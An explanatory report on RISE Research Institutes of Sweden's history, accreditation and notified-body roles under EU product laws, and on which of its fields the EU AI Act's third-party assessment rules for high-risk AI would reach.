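# RISE Research Institutes of Sweden as a notified body and certifier, and its possible role under the EU AI Act

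## Testing, certification, accreditation and notification, and how RISE came to do them

RISE Research Institutes of Sweden is a state-owned Swedish research institute. It also tests and certifies products, and carries out some of the checks that European Union law requires before certain goods may be sold. As Sweden's national metrology institute, it keeps the country's reference standards for quantities such as length, mass and time.

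This work is relevant to AI because the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes much of its system of rules and procedures from the law on ordinary products. The Act places its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or used in listed sensitive areas such as recruitment. For some of these systems, the maker cannot rely on its own assessment alone and needs an outside assessor.

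Sweden has few candidates for that job. It also had few in the older field of measurement. In 2007, SP, the institute that later became RISE, was the only Swedish body that could assess measuring instruments under EU law, and the only one for non-automatic scales, according to SOU's *Vissa metrologifrågor* (2007), the report of a government inquiry into measurement law. Europe as a whole had about 80 such bodies for measuring instruments and more than 300 for scales, and a manufacturer could choose any of them. Those counts are old, but EU product law still allows that choice. A Swedish firm without a Swedish assessor can use a German one, so a domestic assessor matters more for convenience than for access to the market.

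### What the terms mean

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, system or organisation meets set requirements. The maker may do it alone, or an outside body may take part. People often use the words for its parts interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about what RISE may do.

Testing determines a property of an object by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory heats a sample or applies a voltage and reports the result, without necessarily judging whether it is good enough. In an inspection, an inspector examines an item and decides whether it meets the requirements, sometimes using professional experience rather than measurement alone. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, management system or person meets set requirements. The certifier bases this statement on a review of evidence, which may include other people's test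 reports.

In accreditation, a national accreditation body examines a laboratory, inspector or certifier and formally finds it competent for a stated scope. In notification, a member state reports to the European Commission that a body is competent to carry out third-party conformity assessment under a named EU law, which makes it a notified body.

Each kind of assessor works to its own international standard.

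| Activity | What the assessor does | Standard | Typical object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and calibration | Measures a property, or compares an instrument with a more accurate one | ISO/IEC 17025 | A cable sample, a reference weight |
| Inspection | Examines an item and judges it against requirements | ISO/IEC 17020 | A meter in service |
| Product certification | Reviews the evidence on a product and attests to the result | ISO/IEC 17065 | A model of fire door |
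| Management system certification | Audits how an organisation runs its work | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A firm's information security routines |
| Certification of persons | Examines an individual's competence | ISO/IEC 17024 | A boiler operator |
| Validation and verification | Checks whether a claim is plausible or true | ISO/IEC 17029 | A factory's emissions report |

RISE holds accreditation for every row of the table, according to its *Accreditation and third party approval*. It is accredited mostly as a Type A inspection body, which must be independent of the parties involved. In a few cases it is accredited as a Type C body, which may have closer ties to the items it inspects as long as it keeps the roles apart.

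RISE has certificates for its own operations under ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. These certificates concern how RISE manages quality and, unlike accreditation, do not establish that a given laboratory can perform a given test. RISE often holds flexible accreditation, which covers a field rather than a single method, so a client may not find a method in the public register even though RISE can perform it under accreditation. This flexibility does not apply to notification, which requires a separate decision for each EU law.

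### One product from the laboratory to the market

As a hypothetical example, a Swedish firm wants to sell a safety controller throughout the EU. The controller is a small programmable unit connected to a light curtain in front of a metal press. When a hand breaks the beam, the controller stops the press.

Since the mid-1980s, EU product legislation of this type has set essential requirements for how a product must perform and left its construction to the maker. The technical detail is in harmonised European standards. According to the International Trade Administration's *Sweden Country Commercial Guide*, only three organisations can develop these: CEN, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. A maker that follows such a standard gains a legal presumption that its product meets the requirements the standard covers, and for many products it can then do the whole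 assessment itself. In this example, the controller has a novel design that the standards cover only in part, so the firm needs a notified body.

The firm first sends samples of the controller to an accredited laboratory. Engineers there expose them to heat, vibration and radio interference, and measure the delay between a broken beam and the stop signal. Their timer's calibration is traceable to the international definition of the second through an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty. The laboratory is responsible to its client for its measurements of the samples it received, but not for units produced later or software the firm installs afterward.

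The firm then compiles the technical file, which contains drawings, a risk assessment, a description of the software, the test reports and a list of the standards the firm applied. It is responsible for the file's accuracy and must keep the file available to the authorities for years after the last unit leaves the factory.

In a type-examination, the notified body's staff then study the file and a specimen, ask for further tests if they need them, and issue or refuse a certificate. Under other procedures, a notified body also monitors production, for instance by auditing the factory's quality system. It is responsible to its client under their contract, and EU product laws generally require it to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the risk. Its liability to injured third parties is less settled. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice considered a claim against TÜV Rheinland, a German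 notified body that had assessed the quality system of a maker of defective breast implants. The court left the conditions for such liability largely to national law.

Once it has the certificate, the firm signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the controller. Neither RISE nor any authority awards the mark. RISE tells clients that manufacturers, or importers into the EU, are responsible for ensuring that products meet the requirements. If a defective controller lets the press injure someone, the injured person can claim under product liability law, first against the manufacturer, or against the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. They have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. A certificate is not in itself a defence. A new EU directive, which expressly counts software as a product, applies to products that reach the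 market after 9 December 2026.

Public control comes last, and SOU describes it as supervision after the fact through market surveillance. An authority picks out products already on sale, asks for the file, runs its own tests and can order a seller to withdraw products that fail. In Sweden, the Work Environment Authority does this for machinery. Its checks do not relieve the maker of responsibility, and most products are never checked.

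The type-examination certificate in this chain shows that a competent outsider examined one version of one design against a particular set of requirements and found that it met them. Buyers tend to assume the certificate proves more, but it does not show that every unit matches the design, that the controller is safe in a use the maker never described, or that it outperforms a rival. It also does not cover a later change to the design unless the notified body has examined that change too. This limit hardly matters for a steel bracket, but it is serious for software that its maker updates every few weeks.

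### From state authority to RISE

RISE built these roles on the work of an older state testing institute. In March 1916 Kungl. Maj:t (1916), the royal government, asked parliament for 800,000 kronor to build and equip the institute. The site was on Djurgården in Stockholm, whereas most of the accredited units are now in Borås, a town in western Sweden. According to SOU, the authority, Statens Provningsanstalt, dates from 1920. By 1973 it was setting up two departments in Borås, one for testing and measurement and one for authorised calibration laboratories.

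According to Swedac's *An authority for quality and safety*, those two departments were the origin of Swedac, the Swedish Board for Accreditation and Conformity Assessment. A separate authority was formed in 1983, began work on accrediting testing laboratories in 1989 and took the name Swedac in 1991. Swedac thus began inside the institute whose competence it now supervises. Nothing in this history suggests that the shared origin affects decisions today, but it explains why the two organisations are in the same town and divide the work between them so clearly.

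In 1993, SP became a limited company, still owned by the state. Sweden opened its conformity assessment system the same year, allowing accredited private laboratories and inspection bodies to perform checks that the rules required, according to *Country Information Sweden* from WELMEC, the European cooperation body for legal metrology. State monopolies had previously done such testing, according to Swedac's *Accreditation in three minutes*. Swedac also took over the assessment of notified bodies in 1993. SP kept its laboratories but now had to sell its services in a market, overseen by a separate authority.

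In 1997, the state and the Knowledge Foundation, a Swedish research funder, set up a holding company for industrial research institutes. According to RISE's *Our history*, the state became the holding company's sole owner in 2007, and in 2009 the company took the name RISE and acquired all the shares in SP. SP had taken the name SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden in 2007. RISE's own chronology dates SP's merger with Innventia, a pulp and paper institute, and Swedish ICT, an information technology group, to 1 April 2016.

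In the merger, SP's company changed its name to RISE Research Institutes of Sweden AB rather than dissolving, according to EMPIR's *The RISE institutes Innventia, SP, and Swedish ICT have merged*, a notice from a European metrology research programme. The company's registration certificate, *e-Registreringsbevis* (2023), supports this, dating the company from 19 March 1993 and its present name from 16 March 2017. This matters for the authorisations because accreditation attaches to a legal entity, so the renamed company could keep its accreditation, whereas a new one would have had to show its competence again.

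SP's laboratories passed to RISE, along with its accreditation number, 1002. A February 2026 copy of Swedac's register lists units under RISE's accreditation in eight towns, from Lund to Umeå. The certification business is in Borås, with separate units for products and notification, management systems, persons, and validation and verification. RISE also kept the old testing authority's records from 1920 to 1993. In *Beslut efter inspektion av arkivvården hos RISE Research Institutes of Sweden AB* (2018), the National Archives (Riksarkivet) ordered RISE to describe these records and either apply to keep them longer or hand them over.

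RISE inherited SP's metrology role almost unchanged. A 1989 ordinance had made SP responsible for 32 quantities, from length to spectral irradiance. Its replacement, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om riksmätplatser* (2019), assigns the same 32 to RISE and leaves four quantities in ionising radiation to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority. RISE runs 14 national laboratories for this work, according to RISE's *National Metrology Institute*, and the national time scale is still called UTC(SP), after the old initials. The role gives RISE no power to certify anything, but it helps the testing business because the people who maintain the country's most accurate measurement references work in the same organisation as those who test products.

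### Swedac's two functions

Swedac has two roles in relation to RISE. As the national accreditation body, it assesses whether RISE's laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent, and then supervises them. EU Regulation 765/2008 allows only one such body per country. Swedac is also the notifying authority for most product laws and for the AI Act, so it designates notified bodies and reports them to the Commission.

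According to Swedac's *Notification, Notified body*, a body that wants to be notified must first obtain an accreditation decision for that purpose, tied to one directive or regulation. That directive or regulation and the activity together determine whether the body acts as a certifier, an inspector or a laboratory. RISE says the assessment also covers independence, impartiality and financial stability. After designating the body, Swedac must notify the Commission and the other member states under section 9 of the 2011 act on accreditation and technical control, published in Svensk författningssamling (2011), the official statute series.

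Swedac's *Accreditation no: 1002* lists RISE's notified-body status as a field of accreditation, next to the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025. The wider register also has notified-body fields under the standards for product and management system certification. An accreditation to test electronics therefore does not entitle RISE to issue a certificate under any EU law, and notification under one law does not extend to another. RISE is a notified body under about ten directives and regulations, each through a separate decision.

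Medical devices are an exception. An amendment, *Lag om ändring i lagen (2011:791) om ackreditering och teknisk kontroll* (Svensk författningssamling, 2017), removed bodies under the EU's two medical device regulations from Swedac's designation rules, and the Medical Products Agency designates them instead. The agency designated RISE's medical device subsidiary, RISE Medical Notified Body AB, which RISE has since sold to the German group TÜV NORD.

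For the bodies that Swedac notifies, notification depends on accreditation, but losing accreditation does not automatically end the notification. Under section 10 of the 2011 act, in its original wording, Swedac "may" restrict, suspend or withdraw a notification when a body no longer meets the requirements or has seriously neglected its duties. EU product laws that follow the common model instead require the notifying authority to act, and to choose the measure according to how serious the failure is. Since Swedac takes both decisions, a Swedish body seems unlikely to keep its notification for long after losing its accreditation. The Swedish government's bill behind the act provided for appeals against decisions on accreditation and against the restriction or withdrawal of a notification.

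## The product laws under which RISE is a notified body

RISE is a notified body under nine current EU product laws. Swedac's public register lists these laws and the groups of products that RISE may assess under each. The table is based on a January 2026 copy of the register, in which the scope documents for these laws are dated 3 March 2025.

| Law | Field | What RISE may assess |
|---|---|---|
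| Regulation (EU) 2016/425 | Personal protective equipment | 17 groups, including head, eye and respiratory protection and equipment against falls |
| Regulation (EU) 305/2011 | Construction products | Dozens of groups, including doors, glass, structural timber, cables and fire alarms |
| Directive 2006/42/EC | Machinery | Logic units that ensure safety functions |
| Directive 2014/30/EU | Electromagnetic compatibility | Electric and electronic apparatus |
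| Directive 2014/31/EU | Non-automatic weighing instruments | The whole category |
| Directive 2014/32/EU | Measuring instruments | Electricity, heat and water meters, measuring systems for other liquids, taximeters, automatic scales and material measures |
| Directive 2014/34/EU | Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Electrical and non-electrical equipment for mines and for places with explosive gas or dust |
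| Directive 2014/53/EU | Radio equipment | Radio equipment, with no subdivision |
| Directive 2014/90/EU | Marine equipment | Fire protection equipment |

The register has a tenth entry, for an old medical-device directive, which may explain why RISE counts about ten.

A notification also limits the procedures a body may use. For electricity meters, Swedac's *Scope of accreditation* (2023) for measuring instruments allowed RISE to examine a meter type, audit the factory's quality system and verify finished meters. For taximeters, it allowed only the first two. The same document gives RISE's notified-body number, 0402. When a notified body also checks production, its number generally appears next to the CE mark, so a buyer can trace the check to RISE.

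The number of notifications is a poor guide to how much manufacturers need RISE, because some laws make using a notified body optional. The directive on electromagnetic compatibility, which limits the interference that devices cause and must withstand, always lets manufacturers do the assessment themselves. Shop scales must go through a notified body before they can be placed on the market. Marine equipment must always do so too, and it carries a wheel-shaped mark instead of the CE mark.

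Construction is by far the longest part of the list, and RISE has several roles in it. For some products it certifies that the factory keeps performance constant. For others it acts only as a notified laboratory, which measures performance and leaves production control to the maker. The register also lists RISE as a technical assessment body, which assesses construction products that no harmonised standard fully covers so that their makers can still obtain a CE mark.

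A RISE certificate does not necessarily mean that EU law required one, because much of RISE's certification is outside its work as a notified body. The register includes archive boxes, safes, ladders, alarm systems and the control units that Swedish tax rules require in cash registers. RISE certifies these under national rules or voluntary schemes, and it type-approves building products under the Swedish Planning and Building Act.

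### Machinery: one product group

According to Swedac's register, RISE's notification under the Machinery Directive covers only logic units to ensure safety functions. These are one of the 23 categories of machinery and safety components that Annex IV of the directive lists as requiring special procedures. Other categories include circular saws, metal presses and devices for lifting people.

A logic unit sits between a machine's safety devices and its power supply. It receives signals from emergency stops, door switches or light curtains, applies fixed rules to them, and switches the motor or valve on or off. Logic units range from simple relay modules the size of a paperback to larger programmable controllers. An undetected fault in the unit could disable every safety device connected to it, so designers often build in two channels that process the same signals and check each other. If their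 results differ, the unit stops the machine.

As a notified body, RISE could examine the controller in the earlier example of a metal press, because the controller is a logic unit. It could not examine the press in that role, or the light curtain, which falls under a separate Annex IV category for protective devices that detect people. RISE's *Safety of Machinery and CE Marking* describes the notification more loosely, as one for "safety components", before naming logic units such as control systems and safety modules, so the register is the better guide to what RISE may certify.

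RISE uses accredited methods to evaluate the hardware and software of safety-related controls against two standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. ISO 13849 grades each safety function from performance level a to e, according to the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At level e, the strictest, that probability must be below one in ten million. Engineers calculate this probability from the reliability of the components, the arrangement of the channels and the share of faults that the unit detects itself. Software does not wear out, so the standard instead sets requirements for how the maker specifies, writes and tests it.

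Other companies' machinery scopes do not extend RISE's. RISE lists RISE SMP among the group companies with their own testing accreditation. This is apparently the firm in Swedac's June 2026 register entry *SMP Svensk Maskinprovning AB*, which covers tests of forestry and earth-moving machines.

### The new Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, repeals the directive and applies from 20 January 2027, which is only weeks away. RISE's notification under the directive does not carry over to the regulation.

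It is unconfirmed whether Swedac has notified RISE under the new regulation. The January 2026 register entry does not list it. RISE's *The Machinery Regulation*, in a version from September 2026, offers "EC type approval for logic units through our work as a notified body" among services for both the old law and the new. It does not state that RISE holds a notification under the new one, and it uses the directive's term "EC type" rather than the regulation's "EU type-examination". Swedac may have notified RISE during 2026, in which case NANDO, the European Commission's public database of notified bodies, should show it. A manufacturer planning to sell a logic unit after 20 January would be wise to check there before signing a contract.

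The same web page lists risk analysis, training and "expert support on cyber security and AI requirements". Any consultant may sell such advisory services, so offering them is not evidence of an authorisation.

Other institutes are further along, at least in public. The Danish Technological Institute, RISE's Danish counterpart, states in *Type examination of machinery* that it is a notified body and performs EU type-examination under the new regulation. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, the group in which these bodies agree on common practice, allows for certificates issued before 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can use these certificates only from that date, but a body that is ready early can have them in place for its clients by then. Their maximum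 validity of five years runs from the day of issue.

The regulation also changes when a manufacturer needs an outside assessor. Its Annex I lists the riskier products in two parts. For products in Part B, which includes ordinary logic units, the manufacturer can still do the assessment alone if it applies harmonised standards in full. For products in Part A, it must always use a notified body. Part A includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in.

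For that built-in category, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery recommends that the notified body assess only the embedded system, not the complete machine. This brings the work closer to what RISE already does, since an assessor of control systems would not need expertise in the whole press or robot. However, the recommendation does not authorise RISE to do the work. RISE's scope now covers conventional logic units, and Swedac would presumably have to assess its competence in machine learning before adding the new categories.

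### Radio equipment in Europe and the United States

RISE's notification for radio equipment is broader, with a single entry that covers the whole field. The Radio Equipment Directive applies to products that deliberately send or receive radio waves to communicate or to locate things, from phones and wireless headsets to radar sensors. These products must be safe, avoid harmful interference and use the radio spectrum efficiently. Since August 2025, many internet-connected products must also meet cybersecurity requirements, such as protecting networks and personal data.

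A manufacturer needs a notified body only when it does not follow the harmonised standards on spectrum use or on additional requirements such as cybersecurity, or when no such standard exists. RISE then carries out a type-examination. Makers of new kinds of product are more likely to need this service than makers of conventional radios, because the standards often do not yet cover new products.

A European certificate has no force in the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio equipment. The FCC requires certification for most radio transmitters and leaves much of that work to private telecommunication certification bodies, which review test reports and issue approvals on its behalf. RISE has a separate designation for this work. Swedac's register lists it as a "designated body", with six equipment classes for the United States. Three are for licensed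 equipment, whose operators need permission to use a frequency, and three are for unlicensed devices. The Swedish scope document dates from 11 July 2025.

RISE can act in this role because the EU and the United States have a mutual recognition agreement, under which each side accepts certain assessments by bodies the other has designated. RISE also reports designations for Australia and Switzerland, and another for testing products bound for South Korea. According to Swedac, RISE's radio laboratory in Borås is accredited for testing under an FCC programme and for Canada. A Swedish maker of wireless sensors could therefore have RISE test a product once and then certify it for two markets, under two authorisations.

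### Medical devices: from RISE MNB to bankruptcy

RISE's medical notifications involve two companies and two generations of law. The tenth law in Swedac's list for RISE itself is Directive 93/42/EEC, the old Medical Devices Directive, with a scope document dated 7 March 2025. The notification dates from when Swedac still oversaw medical notified bodies, before the reform that *Anpassningar till EU:s nya förordningar om medicinteknik* (Regeringen, 2017) proposed.

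RISE cannot certify new devices under this entry. Notifications under the directive lapsed in May 2021, when Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, began to apply. Long transition periods let some devices with old certificates stay on the market, and the body that issued a certificate generally has to keep monitoring the device. That duty may be why the entry was still listed four years later.

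RISE used a separate company for the new regulation. It founded RISE Medical Notified Body AB (RISE MNB) as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2022, according to TÜV NORD, which later became the company's owner. The stated aims were to strengthen the Swedish medical technology industry and give clients access to the whole EU market.

The Medical Products Agency designated RISE MNB on 7 March 2024 (RISE MNB, *Sweden has a new notified body for medical devices*, 2024). The company received its own number, 3033 (RISE MNB, *Notification*, 2025). Sweden already had a notified body under the regulation, Intertek Medical Notified Body AB, which received its designation in May 2020 (Mezher, *Swedish notified body is 14th designated under MDR*, 2020).

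RISE MNB entered the market late. Manufacturers with certificates under the old directive had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 to benefit from the transition rules, so the new company had about eleven weeks to attract them. It announced its first certificate under the regulation on 11 March 2025, a year after its designation, according to RISE MNB's *News*.

In June 2025 the company applied to assess in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests, which fall under a separate regulation. Sweden had no notified body for them at the time, according to RISE MNB (2025), so Swedish manufacturers had to use notified bodies abroad. The company was still waiting for permission when RISE sold it.

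The sale to TÜV NORD became public on 15 January 2026. RISE MNB (2026) said in its announcement that ongoing certifications would continue as planned and its working methods would stay essentially the same. TÜV NORD Scandinavia MNB's *News* reported the acquisition on 17 February, under the company's new name. From then on, RISE had no notified body for the Medical Device Regulation.

Five months later, on 22 July 2026, the company entered bankruptcy proceedings, according to *TÜV NORD Scandinavia MNB Is Bankrupt*, an article by OpenRegulatory, a consultancy on medical-device rules. OpenRegulatory cites the Swedish company register but describes its account of the causes as speculation. It adds that TÜV NORD's other notified bodies, in Germany and Poland, are separate legal entities and not part of the bankruptcy.

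The effect on certificates is unclear, and there is no known official statement about them from the Medical Products Agency or the bankruptcy administrator. OpenRegulatory's *TÜV NORD Scandinavia MNB (formerly RISE MNB)* (2026) reported that the company's NANDO entry still appeared active on 12 August, and advised clients to ask the agency or the administrator about their certificates and deadlines. The active entry is weak evidence that the company was still operating, because the database can be out of date.

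Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body's certificates may stay valid for nine months after it stops work if another notified body confirms in writing that it will take over responsibility for the devices. If the Swedish company ceased its activities on the day the proceedings began, that period would end in late April 2027. A stricter version of the rule applies if the authority withdraws the designation, and in either case the manufacturer has to find a new notified body.

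RISE itself kept its medical laboratories. Swedac renewed or amended the accreditation of RISE's testing unit for medical technology and diagnostics on 16 January 2026, the day after the sale became public. A May copy of Swedac's register still lists an accredited department for medical technology in Borås, with biological examinations in its scope. RISE also has three laboratories approved for good laboratory practice, a quality system required for safety studies of some medical products before approval. Their work includes testing whether materials are toxic to cells.

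The February 2026 register also lists management systems for medical devices as one of RISE's accredited fields. This suggests that RISE can still certify a manufacturer's quality system against ISO 13485, but that certificate does not replace one from a notified body. A Swedish firm with a new patient monitor can ask RISE to test it, but then has to take the results to a notified body elsewhere, such as Intertek.

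## When the AI Act requires an outside assessor, and which of RISE's fields it reaches

The AI Act rarely adds a new requirement for outside assessment, except for some biometric systems. For regulated products, it relies on the assessment that product law already requires, but gives the assessors more to examine. The Swedish patient monitor, for example, would need a notified body under the EU rules on medical devices whether or not it contained AI. For most other high-risk systems, the Act lets the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, do the assessment alone.

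The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act. They will apply to systems in the listed sensitive areas from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

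A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without an assessment under the Act until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch early, and demand for AI assessments may grow slowly after 2028.

### Two ways to be high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, and that law requires a third party to assess the product.

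A safety component is one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that only plans heating times is not one, because a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. The general part of the guidelines, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they will not be binding even in their final form. However, the Omnibus has since added much the same distinction to the Act.

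The second condition is harder to apply, because several product laws let makers avoid a notified body if they follow harmonised standards in full. The Commission's draft treats such a law as requiring third-party assessment, on the grounds that the legislature considered the product risky enough to demand either an outside assessor or strict use of standards, and that a maker cannot lower the risk class of its AI by picking a different procedure. The EU had already taken this position in its 2025 toy regulation. The Omnibus is consistent with this position, since it provides that high-risk status does not affect the maker's choice of procedure. An AI system can therefore be high-risk without a notified body examining it.

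The Omnibus also adds an exception. A product does not meet the second condition if it needs outside assessment only because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with other users of the radio spectrum.

Article 6(2) covers AI used in the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and social benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The annex lists particular uses in each area, so an AI system is not high-risk merely because a school uses it. Providers can also claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people.

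### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the provider of an Annex III system outside biometrics assesses it through internal control, the procedure in Annex VI. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, without needing a certificate from an outside assessor.

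For the biometric systems in Annex III, a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. It must use a notified body in any of these situations:

- Neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist.
- The provider has applied the harmonised standards only in part, or not at all.
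- Common specifications exist and the provider has not applied them.
- The EU has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body examines only the restricted part.

For products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, the maker follows the product law's own procedure, which then also covers the AI requirements. Some of these laws let makers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products. A maker whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. The Omnibus also provides that a maker does not have to choose third-party assessment only because its product contains high-risk AI. These two rules are hard to reconcile if the AI standards are still incomplete in August 2028, because the first could then prevent self-assessment, so a cautious maker would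 plan for a notified body.

The Act's requirements do not apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B. The EU has to incorporate them into those laws, and assessors continue to follow the sectoral procedures.

Under Annex VII, a notified body first examines the provider's quality management system, meaning the company's routines for handling data, testing models, controlling changes and dealing with incidents. It then checks the technical file for the particular AI system against the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

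Where necessary, the notified body gets full access to the data that the provider used to train, validate and test the system. It can ask for more tests, and it must run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for the request. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system.

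These rules on data, tests and access to models also apply when a notified body assesses AI in a Section A product. The Omnibus added audits of the quality management system to these requirements. The notified body therefore needs staff who can judge data sets and training processes, and a laboratory that tests helmets or gas detectors would not normally employ them.

The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after sale, this doesn't include changes that the provider had planned and documented by the first assessment. Such a system is therefore harder to assess, because the assessor has to approve a range of future behaviour as well as the current version.

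### RISE's nine laws compared with Annex I

Only three of the nine current laws under which RISE is a notified body are in Section A.

| Law | Place in Annex I | What follows for AI in such a product |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Section A | Often high-risk if it is a safety component; the notified body also assesses the AI |
| Personal protective equipment | Section A | Same, except in products against minimal risks |
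| Radio equipment | Section A | Rarely high-risk, because the grounds for outside assessment mostly do not concern health and safety |
| Machinery | Section B since July 2026 | Can be high-risk, but the Machinery Regulation governs the assessment |
| Marine equipment | Section B | Can be high-risk, but the marine directive governs the assessment |
| Construction products | Absent | Not high-risk under Article 6(1) |
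| Measuring instruments | Absent | Not high-risk under Article 6(1) |
| Non-automatic weighing instruments | Absent | Not high-risk under Article 6(1) |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Absent | Not high-risk under Article 6(1) |

Of RISE's fields, equipment for explosive atmospheres is the one the Act most clearly reaches. The Commission gives, as an example of a safety component, an AI system that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown. Under the directive on such equipment, the need for an outside assessor depends on how often an explosive atmosphere is likely to occur. Electrical equipment needs a notified body unless it is meant for places where such an atmosphere is least likely, in which case the maker can assess it alone. That exception does not apply to mines, so an AI gas monitor for a mine would always need a notified body. RISE's notification includes electrical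 equipment for mines, so it could examine the monitor under the directive today. To assess the AI under the Act, it would have to meet further conditions on its competence.

A notified body must carry out a type examination of all protective equipment except simple products, such as gardening gloves. AI is still unusual here. A possible case is a powered respirator in which a trained model regulates the airflow, since a fault could leave the wearer short of clean air. RISE's scope includes respiratory protection.

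The absence of construction products from Annex I matters more, because they make up the longest part of RISE's list. For instance, RISE can assess fire alarms as construction products, and a fire alarm might use AI to tell smoke from steam. A missed fire could kill people, but the AI does not become high-risk by being part of a construction product. However, an alarm with a radio link also falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, and AI in an electricity meter could come under Annex III if it were a safety component in running the power supply. The provider of the meter's AI would use internal control, so RISE would still not assess that AI, despite its notification for meters.

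### Machine learning in machinery

Machinery was the first entry in Section A until the Omnibus moved it to Section B. The stated reason was possible overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. AI in a machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the Commission must now add requirements equivalent to the AI Act's to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for those requirements exist, makers can rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine.

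RISE therefore needs a notification under the Machinery Regulation to enter its most relevant field. A designation under the AI Act would not help, and the Omnibus's new list of codes for what AI Act assessors may cover has no code for machinery.

The Machinery Regulation has its own rules on machine learning, which apply from 20 January 2027, about a year and a half before the AI requirements. The maker's risk assessment must cover behaviour that the machine may develop after sale. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and must be able to record data on its safety decisions. The data must remain available for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

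Among machine-learning components, only those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" always need a notified body, and the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A component that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a model qualifies if the maker trains it once and then freezes it. On a narrow reading it does not, because its behaviour no longer changes, but on a broader reading the training itself counts as evolution.

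The narrow reading would put a logic unit with a frozen model in the group of machinery products that makers can assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards in full. The Commission's draft treats both groups as requiring third-party assessment, so the AI could be high-risk on either reading. But only the broader reading would make a notified body compulsory for frozen models, which are easier to test than models that change in use. Much of RISE's potential work in this field may therefore depend on which reading authorities adopt.

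### Five cases

**A learning component in a safety controller.** The maker of the press controller adds a component that keeps learning from the light curtain's signals so it can stop the press earlier when a hand approaches. From 20 January 2027 the maker needs a notified body, whichever standards it follows. RISE's confirmed scope, limited to logic units under the old directive, does not cover this component. If the maker freezes the model before sale and the narrow reading holds, the product is closer to RISE's present work, but RISE would still need to be notified under the new law.

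**AI in radio equipment.** If a wireless thermostat uses AI to switch off an electric heater before it overheats, the AI has a safety function and so meets the first condition of Article 6(1). It would not escape high-risk status just because the maker can choose self-assessment, but the new exception in the Omnibus probably does remove that status. The European Commission points out that the Radio Equipment Directive lets makers assess product safety themselves even without harmonised standards. The directive can require a notified body for other matters, but the Omnibus expressly provides that spectrum use does not count towards high-risk status. Network security and the protection of personal data seem to fall under the same exception, since they are not health and safety risks in themselves.

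The thermostat's AI would then need no notified body. RISE's notification covers the thermostat as radio equipment, so RISE could still examine its spectrum use or cybersecurity if the maker had not followed the standards. The result might differ for an avalanche beacon, because the directive has special rescue requirements for it. If the beacon's AI were high-risk, the maker could avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards for the radio requirements, and standards or common specifications for the AI. Otherwise the maker could turn to RISE for the radio assessment, but whether RISE could also assess the AI would again depend on its competence in AI.

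Diagnostic software, such as a program that looks for tumours in X-ray images, is itself a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, and a notified body must assess devices in those classes. The AI Act therefore treats the software as high-risk, and from August 2028 the same body must also assess it against that Act. RISE cannot do this because it sold RISE MNB.

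Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under Annex III from December 2027, and it cannot use the exemption for minor tasks because it profiles people. The provider assesses the software itself through internal control and needs no notified body. RISE's notifications are therefore irrelevant here, and any certificate from RISE or another certifier would be voluntary. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other areas of Annex III. Extending it to employment would create a much larger market than biometrics offers.

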